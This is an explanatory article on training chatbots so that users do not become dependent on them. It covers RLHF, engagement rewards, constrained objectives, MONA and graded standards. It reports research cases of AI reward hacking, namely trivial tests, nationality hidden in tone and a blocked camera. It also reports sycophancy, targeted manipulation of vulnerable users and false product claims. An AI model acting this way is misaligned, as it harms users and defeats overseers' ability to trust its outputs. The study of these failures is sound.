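# Non-dependence as a training objective or constraint for conversational AI

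## How training shapes a chatbot's relationship with its users

Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained to hold a conversation. People use them for code, homework and letters, and many also bring them personal troubles. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 10% of adults and 12% of teenagers used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Non-dependence as a training objective is the idea that developers should train these assistants so that users do not come to need them at the expense of their relationships with other people or their own abilities. Developers could include this aim in the score that training tries to raise, or treat it as a limit that training must stay within. Researchers have trained models on few such objectives and studied the effects of even fewer on real users,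 so much of the evidence comes from tests of model replies and from related fields such as psychotherapy, tutoring and health apps. The proposals respond to ordinary training, which rewards an assistant for replies that people like and, in some products, for replies that keep them talking.

### What happens after pretraining

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which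 has also gone through the later stages of training, together called post-training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, and stops.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by existing models, and train the model to imitate those answers. The model then answers questions, though the quality varies.

The second stage collects preference comparisons. Human raters read two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers work with comparisons because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a reply to a panicking student a good one, whereas most people can pick the better of two. They then use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any reply a single number. In the notation of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025),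 the reward model r predicts the raters' choices by this formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two replies, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two replies have equal scores, the formula predicts an even split among raters. If y₁ scores one point higher, it has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices. It can then score replies that no rater has read.

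The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because unchecked optimization can produce repetitive or nonsensical text. Together, the three stages are the classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

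In commercial practice, the reward combines several signals. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave an unusually plain account of its own in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weight of these signals shapes the resulting model. An objective against dependence would therefore be either one more signal among many or a constraint on the whole.

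The classic recipe rewards single replies, whereas multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards whole conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026), a current version of the method, first trains a second model to play the user and then keeps it fixed. The assistant holds a group of complete conversations with this simulated user on the same task. The algorithm compares the conversations' rewards within the group and makes replies from those that did better than the rest more likely. A question in the second turn can therefore earn credit for a good result in the tenth.

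The difference matters for dependence because much of the potential harm builds up slowly. One comforting reply may be entirely appropriate, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, but a long run of replies that each reinforce a user's withdrawal from other people may do damage, and a test that scores one reply at a time will miss it. Multi-turn training covers a conversation rather than a single reply, but by itself it does not cover the following month or anything else that happens after the user closes the app.

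### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward model's score predicts which reply a paid rater would pick. Developers use it as a proxy for what they want to improve, which is how well the assistant serves its users. Gaming a proxy means raising it without achieving what it stands for.

For example, a call centre manager who wants callers' problems solved quickly might measure the average length of a call. The measure works at first, because staff who know their job finish sooner. Once the manager ties bonuses to it, staff begin to rush, pass difficult callers to other departments, and occasionally drop calls. The average falls, but the same people ring back the next day with the same problem. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases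 to be a good measure."

A language model can learn to game its reward without any intention to do so, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score. Lambert writes that when training goes on too long, the reward typically keeps climbing while the quality that people care about rises, levels off and then declines. He reports a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split preference data in two and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized an assistant against one reward model and checked it with the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped showing up on the second. Early chat models showed signs of this gaming. They gave long, confident answers that scored well without helping more, and they were prone to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

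### Why approval and continued use can favour dependence

Approval and continued use are both proxies for having helped someone. They can be measured within seconds or minutes of a reply, whereas the harms of dependence build up over months and mostly outside the chat, for example when a user stops calling a friend. Suppose a lonely user writes to an assistant, which can either promise that it is always there for her or ask whether an old friend might like to hear from her. The promise is pleasant and makes another message likely. The question may feel like a brush-off, and if she does get in touch with the friend, the conversation ends. A reward based on approval or further messages will therefore tend to favour the promise, and training will make such promises more common although nobody asked for them. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable chatbot behaviour, has a checklist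 of such phrases, including "I'm always here for you" and reproaches like "I thought you forgot about me".

There is direct evidence that optimizing a chatbot for continued use increases that use. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tested this on Chai, an app where people chat with characters designed as friends or mentors. In the simplest version of their method, a reply counted as good if the user answered it. They trained a reward model on such labels, had the chatbot draft several replies, and sent the user the one with the highest score. In live comparisons on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and the share of users who kept coming back rose by more than 30%. The study measured conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and return visits, but not whether users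 were better off, so it doesn't show how the extra use affected them.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an analysis of real conversations by heavy users, gives some idea of which replies a reward for continued use would favor. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and a user who is already absorbed may both draw out such messages and stay longer. The reward would still reinforce the chatbot's declarations of love, even if they did not cause the user to stay.

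Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment most relevant to dependence, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, already safety-trained, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users brought a chatbot therapist problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the therapist, approved of encouragement to give in. Even when that minority made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still advising everyone else properly. It scored about the same as the original model on general tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers built this weakness into the simulated users, but the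 same concern applies to real users if some of them approve of replies that are bad for them, as those who already depend on a chatbot seem likely to do.

In a milder, public case in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal to its training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT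 more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relayed a New York Times report that a candidate version of the update had won its trials because users came back more often, despite objections from the team responsible for the model's tone. If this second-hand account is right, OpenAI chose the model partly because it increased continued use, as well as training it partly on user approval.

### Reliance, dependence and displacement

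Reliance on a chatbot means turning to it for help or comfort, whether or not this is good for the user. A nurse who talks through a hard shift with a chatbot on the bus home relies on it, and may be better off for doing so.

Dependence is reliance that leaves the user worse off without the assistant, or crowds out other people and abilities, in a way the user would not endorse on reflection. For example, a man who used to settle small quarrels with his partner himself now asks the assistant what to say each time. He no longer manages without it, and wishes he did. The condition about reflection is needed because people are also worse off without things they have no reason to give up, such as glasses.

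Displacement happens when contact with the assistant replaces contact with people. For example, a student might drop her Sunday call to her brother and spend the hour with the chatbot. Displacement often accompanies dependence but can occur without it, since she may have had good reason to drop the calls.

How often someone uses a chatbot is not enough to show whether they depend on it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who overrely on companion chatbots, identifies dependence by what has become secondary to the chatbot, not just by how often they use it. The simulated users in *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots handle one-sided attachment, become dependent in stages that have little to do with hours of use. They first ask "What should I do?" where they could have asked for options, then seek the chatbot's assurance that relying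 on it is reasonable, and finally struggle to decide without it and are reluctant to look for help elsewhere.

Researchers can define overreliance on AI for factual tasks fairly clearly, as accepting a wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues note that there is no equivalent test for comfort. They look instead for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or corrosive of the user's autonomy, and they record harm separately. In 114 conversations donated by 110 adults who used the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, they found at least one relevant behaviour in 63.2% and an observable harm in 10.5%. The 63.2% figure is not an estimate of dependence, because the most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is not necessarily harmful. They found displacement of human contact in only one conversation, but this is weak evidence that it is rare, since researchers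 can't tell from a transcript that a user missed a call to a brother unless the user mentions it.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice. Those who used chatbots more for companionship at the start tended to do so later as well (a standardized coefficient of 0.49, where 0 means no relation), and sustained companionship use predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) proposes that once people work through their feelings mainly with a chatbot that never tires, the friction of human relationships becomes easier to avoid and harder to bear. The causal order is still uncertain, because people whose friendships were already thinning may be the ones who take up a chatbot. A four-week randomized trial with 981 participants, which AI Frontiers described in *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025),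 found that heavy users were lonelier and more dependent, but it left the same question open.

### Ana and Ben

Two imagined users help show what a given objective would do. Ana has moved to a new city and talks to the assistant about her worries for six hours a week. She spends a total of four hours a week with her sister and two friends she has drifted away from. Ben is housebound, has no friends or family within reach, and values his daily conversations with the assistant.

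Judging Ana's case requires knowing what the six hours replaced, which her chat history does not show. If they fill evenings that the move left empty, the assistant has displaced nobody and may be helping her through a difficult period. If they replace time she used to spend with her sister and friends, it is helping those relationships lapse. Ben relies on the assistant more heavily than Ana does, in the sense that he has nothing else, and he would be much worse off without it. Yet if he thinks it over and is content with the arrangement, he is not dependent under the definition above, and repeatedly nudging him towards friends he does not have would be unkind and useless.

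A reward for continued use scores extra hours from Ana and Ben in the same way. It counts Ana's seventh hour as a gain whether that hour replaces television or a visit to her sister. An objective meant to do better raises three questions. First, how would a developer measure success when the company's records cover little of the user's life outside the chat? Second, how could training raise the measured number without changing Ana's week? Third, how much would the objective reduce the chatbot's usefulness to someone like Ben, users' satisfaction, and the company's standing against competitors that still reward every extra hour?

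## Penalty, constraint, or no incentive at all

Suppose a developer could score each version of an assistant on its usefulness, R, and the dependence it produces, D. Training could subtract D from the reward or set a limit on D. A third approach leaves D out of the reward and instead prevents the assistant from gaining reward by changing the user.

### A price or a cap

The penalty form trains the model to

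maximize R − λD

where λ (lambda) is a price, the amount of usefulness the developer will give up to lower dependence by one point. The constraint form trains it to

maximize R subject to D ≤ d

where d is the cap. Reinforcement learning researchers call a problem of this shape a constrained Markov decision process: a series of decisions in which the learner makes one total as large as it can while keeping another under a limit.

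In a hypothetical case, training could produce three assistants for Ana. The clinging one promises that it will always be there. The warm and referring one listens and asks about her sister. The cold one answers the question and stops. The last three columns give R − λD for three values of λ.

| Assistant | R | D | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinging | 10 | 6 | **8.8** | 4 | −8 |
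| Warm and referring | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | **6** | 0 |
| Cold | 5 | 1 | 4.8 | 4 | **2** |

A penalty weight λ below 1/3 selects the clinging assistant, a weight between 1/3 and 2 selects the warm one, and a weight above 2 selects the cold one. A developer can't know these thresholds before training all three. A dependence cap of 3 rules out the clinging assistant and selects the warm one, which is more useful than the cold one. Tightening the cap to 2 also rules out the warm assistant, which leaves only the cold one and lowers usefulness by four points.

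A developer can therefore set a cap badly too, but a cap has the practical advantage of not depending on the units of R. Suppose the company adopts a new reward model whose scores run twice as high. At λ = 0.5, the warm assistant beat the clinging one by 7.5 to 7 on the old scores, but the clinging one wins by 17 to 16.5 on the new ones, although nothing about Ana has changed. A cap of 3 selects the warm assistant both times.

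The best-known use of a cap in training language models limits harmful text. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings, then maximized average reward while keeping average cost under a limit. Separating the two questions also made raters agree more often, on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and about 67% of safety comparisons, against about 62% when one ranking had to cover both.

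To enforce the limit they let the price adjust itself. The quantity that training maximizes, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states compactly, becomes R − λ(D − d) in the notation used here. When average cost is above the cap, λ rises, and when it is below, λ falls. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also handle images, gives the update as

ln λ(next) = ln λ(now) + α · λ(now) · J

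where J is the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit and α sets the size of the step. Using the logarithm keeps λ above zero. Start Ana's example at λ = 0.2 with a cap of 3. The clinging assistant wins at first, its D of 6 is over the cap, and λ climbs. Once λ passes 1/3 the warm assistant wins, its D sits exactly at the cap, and λ stops moving.

Dai and colleagues compared this method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The lowest and highest weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness to the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjusting one. Over three rounds of training, harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, while human judges also found the model more helpful. This is good evidence that a cap on harm can work when raters can see the harm in the reply.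 But they trained only on single replies, and raters can't tell from one reply that a user will become dependent and, for example, stop ringing her sister.

### The users an average hides

Dai and colleagues first applied their limit to every reply to every prompt, then replaced it with a limit on the average. They did this because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible replies. For dependence, this substitution is risky. If 990 of 1,000 users have a D of 0.5 and the other ten have a D of 50, the mean is (990 × 0.5 + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = 0.995, so the assistant satisfies a cap of 1 even though ten people are seriously dependent.

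Training can produce this pattern without any bad luck. Under a cap on average dependence, a model that maximizes R will concentrate dependence in the users for whom each point of it raises R the most. Those are likely to be the people who respond most warmly to clinging. A language model can single such people out, as the one Williams and colleagues trained did. An average cap also allows arrangements that nobody would choose on purpose. With a cap of 2, an assistant that is warm to half its users and cold to the other half has an average D of 2 and an average R of 7, which is higher than it would get by being cold to everyone.

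A per-user cap requires D ≤ d for each person, and the ten users would fail it immediately. A worst-case cap limits the highest D that any user reaches. If everyone has the same limit, the two rules are equivalent for the users a company has measured. They differ when limits vary, since a per-user cap can allow Ben more reliance than Ana. They also differ when the rule has to hold for people nobody has tested, which is the purpose of a worst-case cap.

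Both have serious drawbacks. In a population of millions, the highest reading will often be a measurement error or somebody in Ben's position. If the model cannot tell which users are at risk, it can only safely satisfy a worst-case cap by being cold to everybody. Two compromises are to cap the average D among the worst-off 1% of users, which is 50 in the example, or to penalize the square of D. With squares, the ten heavy cases bring the average penalty to about 25, compared with about 1 if all 1,000 users had a D of about 1.

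Research on harmful text has begun to move in this direction. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. A guarantee would help the ten users only if it covered individuals rather than the mean. Constraining the distribution is more promising, because ten people at 50 show up in a distribution even when they barely affect the average.

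### Dependence compared with what?

Measuring D requires a baseline, because a person is dependent only if the assistant leaves them worse off than they would otherwise be. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that change what their users want. To decide whether a system has influenced someone, the paper compares how that person's preferences develop with the system to how they would have developed if the system had always done nothing.

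Doing nothing is an odd comparison for Ana, who would probably have opened a different chatbot. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers three alternatives, which can give different results for the same person. Suppose Ana saw people for three hours a week when she signed up and now sees them for four.

- A fixed baseline freezes her at the starting point. She has gained an hour, so the assistant looks harmless.
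- A state baseline applies a rule about how people usually change. If newcomers to a city typically reach six hours by this stage, she is two hours short.
- A policy baseline simulates her life with some default assistant, for example one that answers questions and never chats. If the simulation also gives four hours, the assistant has made no difference.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider the policy baseline the most principled if the developer can simulate the whole system well enough. All three baselines give much the same result for Ben, since he had nobody to lose touch with.

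A company can estimate an average effect without simulating anyone, by giving randomly chosen users a different version of the assistant and comparing the groups. But it cannot observe Ana both with and without the assistant. The per-user cap in the previous section would protect the ten users, but it needs a baseline for each user, which no experiment supplies. The average cap needs only group averages, but it does not protect those users.

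### Preferences that the assistant has changed

The definition of dependence also refers to what the user would endorse on reflection, and a year of conversations may change that too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Before any exposure, Bob would rate the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every further exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, showing him the theories is level with leaving him alone after two exposures and ahead after three, so over any longer period its best plan is to convert him. A later survey of Bob's preferences would not reveal a problem, because by then he is satisfied.

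The same could happen to Ana more gently. When she signed up, she might have said that she didn't want a chatbot to replace her friends. A year later, she may say that her friends were hard work and that she likes things as they are. That could be a sensible conclusion about those friends, or the effect of talking to a patient listener that never needed anything from her.

Carroll and colleagues examine eight rules for choosing whose judgement counts, and find fault with all of them. Judging by the person's preferences at the end permits any influence that makes the person approve of it afterwards. Using the preferences at the start instead can keep a person from changing. Their example is Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A model trained on his initial preferences would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he was bound to question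 them later.

Another rule uses the preferences a person would have developed without the system as its standard, much like Carroll's 2022 work on how recommender systems shift preferences. This avoids freezing Charlie's preferences, but it rules out helping him change in ways he would not have managed alone, and that help may be why he opened a therapy chatbot. A stricter rule forbids the system from altering how preferences develop at all, and in most of the paper's examples it permits the system only to do nothing.

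Carroll and colleagues' own proposal lets the system influence a person only if every version of that person who could result rates the outcome at least as highly as having no system. Where the versions disagree sharply, as Bob's do, this rule too may prevent the system from acting at all. Empowerment objectives try to avoid this problem by rewarding the system for expanding what people can do instead of for satisfying what they want. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

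The proposal is too strict to use as a training objective, but it helps in deciding what belongs in D. Ana on her first day and Ana a year later would probably agree that she should still be able to call her sister when something goes wrong, but they might well disagree about whether an evening with the chatbot is wasted. A developer therefore has better grounds for penalizing the loss of Ana's ability to turn to her sister than for penalizing the evenings.

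### Removing the reward for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt draw a different lesson from the difficulty of saying what a person ought to want. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and they give a user's political beliefs as an example. Their path-specific objective does not score the delicate part. It removes the part of the reward that the system earns by way of it. Write Z for the user's state, a for the reply under consideration and ā for a default reply. Ordinary training and path-specific training then differ as follows:

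ordinary: choose a to maximize U(a, Z after a)

path-specific: choose a to maximize U(a, Z after ā)

U is the total reward from this point on. Suppose the promise to always be there makes Ana lonelier, and she sends fifty more messages a month as a result. Ordinary training that rewards continued use credits the promise with those fifty messages. The path-specific calculation uses the number of messages Ana would have sent after a neutral reply, so the promise gets no reward for making her lonelier.

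Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Standard training gradually steered users towards more predictable tastes. All three baselines slowed this drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Loneliness may well not be stable in this sense. An assistant that is always available and never tires could draw Ana away from her friends even if training gave it no incentive to do so.

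Experiments generally cannot identify these effects beyond a single step, so a developer using this method needs a simulation or strong assumptions. The method also removes credit for good influence. If a question about an old friend leads Ana to ring that friend, and Ana is happier for it, the benefit that comes through Ana's changed state does not count. A penalty on D would reward that question, but it would equally reward a rude reply that drove Ana away.

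### Short horizons and an overseer's foresight

Another way to remove the incentive is to shorten the period over which a reply can earn reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize the immediate reward plus all the later rewards it leads to, usually with a discount for delay. MONA keeps only two terms:

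choose a to maximize r(now) + r(approval)

The approval term is an overseer's estimate, made when the model acts, of how much the action improves the prospects for later outcomes. The overseer may be a person, a model or a set of written rules, but must not base the estimate on what actually happened afterward. The model can still learn to plan ahead, as long as the overseer understands why the action is a good idea.

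The three MONA experiments target multi-step strategies, in which an early action sets up a later, unintended reward. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which raised its reward while the code did badly on held-out tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. In another, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Under ordinary training it learned to signal nationality through tone, describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on nationality. In the third, a toy grid, an agent learned to block a camera so that it would be rewarded twice, and MONA removed this behavior too.

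The equivalent would be a support chatbot making a remark in week one that leads Ana to doubt her friends, then giving her comfort in week ten that she needs because of that remark. Under MONA, the remark gets no reward for the later comfort. But MONA does not help when a single reply, such as "I'm always here for you", wins approval that it shouldn't, and Farquhar and colleagues name sycophancy as a case it cannot solve. Whether such a reply is rewarded depends on who approves it and by what standard, which is why written behaviour standards can serve as constraints in this kind of training.

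The method also reduces performance, because the model never learns good strategies that the overseer couldn't have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. Traditional training on single replies already has a short horizon, so for chatbots the choice becomes pressing mainly as developers start rewarding whole conversations.

### Credit for what happens later

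The case for longer horizons is that the good an assistant does, like the harm, often appears late. If Ana rings her friend in week six, something in several hundred earlier replies may have helped, and training has to decide which of them to reinforce. The usual tool is the discounted return, which *MICA* (2026), a method for training emotional-support chatbots, writes as

return at turn t = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

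With γ at 0.95, a reward that arrives a hundred turns later counts for about 0.6% of its value, so the phone call has almost no effect on training. Setting γ to 1 counts the reward in full but credits every earlier reply equally. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on search agents, describes how training with one final signal for a whole sequence punishes the useful steps in a failed attempt along with the mistake.

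Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for training assistants for long-term well-being and offering them as an opt-in mode. In their example, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, and the assistant keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Over several weeks, this may delay an honest look at the situation. The paper suggests three signals for detecting this kind of harm, in rising order of cost.

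The easiest method scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting her to consider the other person's point of view, or offering support without endorsing her account of events. A rater can judge these immediately. Anderson and colleagues say that researchers still have to check these markers against outcomes that matter, and until someone does, they remain proxies.

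A more resource-intensive option is a value model, which learns from finished conversations to predict, partway through a new one, how it will end. If the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 40% to 50% after a reply, that reply can receive a reward of 0.1 immediately. The safe way to add such a bonus is potential-based shaping, where the bonus at each step is the discounted new prediction minus the old one. The intermediate predictions cancel out over a conversation, so the bonuses speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best overall. As Anderson and colleagues point out, this helps with assigning credit but not with deciding what a good outcome is.

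The signal that takes the most work to collect comes from comparing whole conversations and favoring those that end in greater clarity or less regret. This avoids working out which reply led to the outcome, but somebody has to collect the outcomes over time. Critics object that such follow-up is noisy and invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and ask for signals that are opt-in, minimal and protective of privacy. They add that companies already train on engagement, an unaudited signal that also shapes people's lives. They would combine the signals in constrained training, with helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate goals and explicit limits on failures such as manipulation.

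Simulated users could supply long conversations without the wait, but only if they behave enough like real users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared ordinary single-reply training, which starts from real conversations, with training on complete simulated conversations. Only training with the most human-like simulator consistently matched or beat single-reply training. Simulating six months of Ana's life would require a far better simulator than simulating a single conversation convincingly.

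### Rating with hindsight

A less ambitious way to bring in consequences is to show them to the rater. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collects the rating only after a simulated user has acted on the chatbot's advice and a second model has generated what happens next. The paper tests this on shopping, restaurant and course advice. With ordinary immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the advice fell, and the shopping chatbot learned to claim that a television had a feature it lacked.

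In a study with 200 people, participants shopped for items with particular requirements, using a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. Just after the conversation, they rated the two chatbots almost identically, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. Once they learned whether the purchase met their requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Of those who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the other. Because the immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, this is the clearest experimental support for judging a chatbot by what happens after the conversation ends. The study does not provide evidence about dependence, since anyone can check within minutes whether a television has the right resolution.

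The method may also be easier to game for friendships than for televisions. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by being too optimistic. This holds for a television's resolution, but the simulated person's decision does depend on what the chatbot said. In Ana's case, nearly everything that matters about the future is how she will feel and behave, so a chatbot trained this way could learn what makes a simulated Ana thrive instead of what helps the real one.

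Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar in the loan experiment when they replaced the overseer's approval with a simulated consequence, the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The model soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, where the frozen copy picked it up. The researchers conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, and never on what it led to.

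### The risk of steering people's lives

The most serious objection to long-horizon rewards, even with good measurements, is that a model rewarded for how Ana's life looks in six months has an incentive to change her life. Carroll and colleagues show when this incentive appears in a simplified setting with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way switch between them. If the person yields a higher average reward after the switch, however small the gain, a long enough horizon makes it optimal for the model to cause the switch. A longer horizon gives the model more ways to influence someone and more time to collect the resulting reward.

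Designing the reward with good intentions does not remove the problem. A model trained to raise Ana's hours with friends could learn to tell her that an old friend misses her, when it knows nothing about the friend, or to be slightly disappointing in the evenings. Either behavior would lower D.

Training over a longer horizon can also reveal harm that appears only later. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that recommends clickbait because it gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. A system trained over a longer period would learn to avoid clickbait, and they note that this was part of YouTube's motivation for trying longer horizons. Clinging resembles clickbait if Ana eventually tires of the assistant and leaves. If she never leaves, rewarding continued use over a longer horizon strengthens the incentive to cling.

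Long-horizon training therefore needs a good measure of the final outcome, and nobody yet has a measure of dependence good enough for a persuasive system to pursue by whatever means it can find. For now, it is more defensible to measure dependence over months and train on single replies. Follow-up studies would show which reply habits tend to precede harm, and people would use them to revise the overseer's standard. The model's reward would not depend directly on what later happens to Ana. This approach is slow, and it misses any good strategy that the overseer cannot recognize in advance.

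## Grading replies against a written standard

Measuring dependence over months is slow, and developers have mostly done something simpler. They write down how an assistant should reply when a user seems to be growing too attached to it, train the model towards that description, and check its replies against it. The checker reads the conversation and nothing else. Training and testing then aim to raise the average of

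g(x, y) = 1 if reply y to conversation x meets the standard, and 0 otherwise

The objective leaves out D, the dependence that the assistant produces, so a grader can score a million replies without anyone following up with Ana. The model also can't raise its score by steering her life, because the score is fixed once it has replied. But a reply can meet the standard without helping her.

### OpenAI's taxonomy

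The fullest public account of this approach is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company maps the ways a conversation could do harm, measures how often they occur, asks outside clinicians to review its definitions, post-trains the model, and measures again. It puts the definitions into taxonomies, detailed guides that each describe a kind of sensitive conversation and the good and bad replies to it, and uses them to teach the model and track its behaviour. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating replies from different models.

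OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures are rough because a detector for something so rare will also flag people without heightened attachment.

OpenAI's update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 improved the model on all of the company's measures. On more than 1,000 hard conversations, automated graders scored the new version at 97% compliance, compared with 50% for the August version. In live use, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the taxonomy became about 80% less common. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesired ones from the new version than from the older GPT-4o. The 42% figure doesn't contradict the other two because it uses GPT-4o as its baseline, and it is the only one based on people's judgement of the replies.

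The jump from 50% to 97% is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety report published with the model, gives the exact scores as 0.507 and 0.976. It also explains that OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was likely to score poorly. The graders were language models that checked only whether a reply contained anything OpenAI's policy disallows, so a curt or useless reply could pass.

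The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time. Two raters who each called half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians share a standard, but only loosely. A score of 97% therefore shows that the model follows OpenAI's taxonomy closely, as judged by an automated grader. It can't show equally close agreement with clinicians, because they don't agree that closely with one another.

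### Real-world relationships and reflective endorsement

The taxonomies are based on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. A 2025 revision made explicit that the model should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that, with users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". A grader can apply both rules to a transcript reasonably well. For example, an assistant breaks both if it tells a user that it understands her better than her sister does.

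Under *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train its AI model Claude, reliance is acceptable in forms that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. This may not hold if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in their interest. Claude may give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good and not out of compulsion.

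Anthropic's test comes closer to the definition of dependence, but it is much harder to grade against, because a transcript rarely shows what a user would endorse after thinking it over. OpenAI's rules will probably give the wrong result more often for unusual users, but two graders applying them are more likely to agree.

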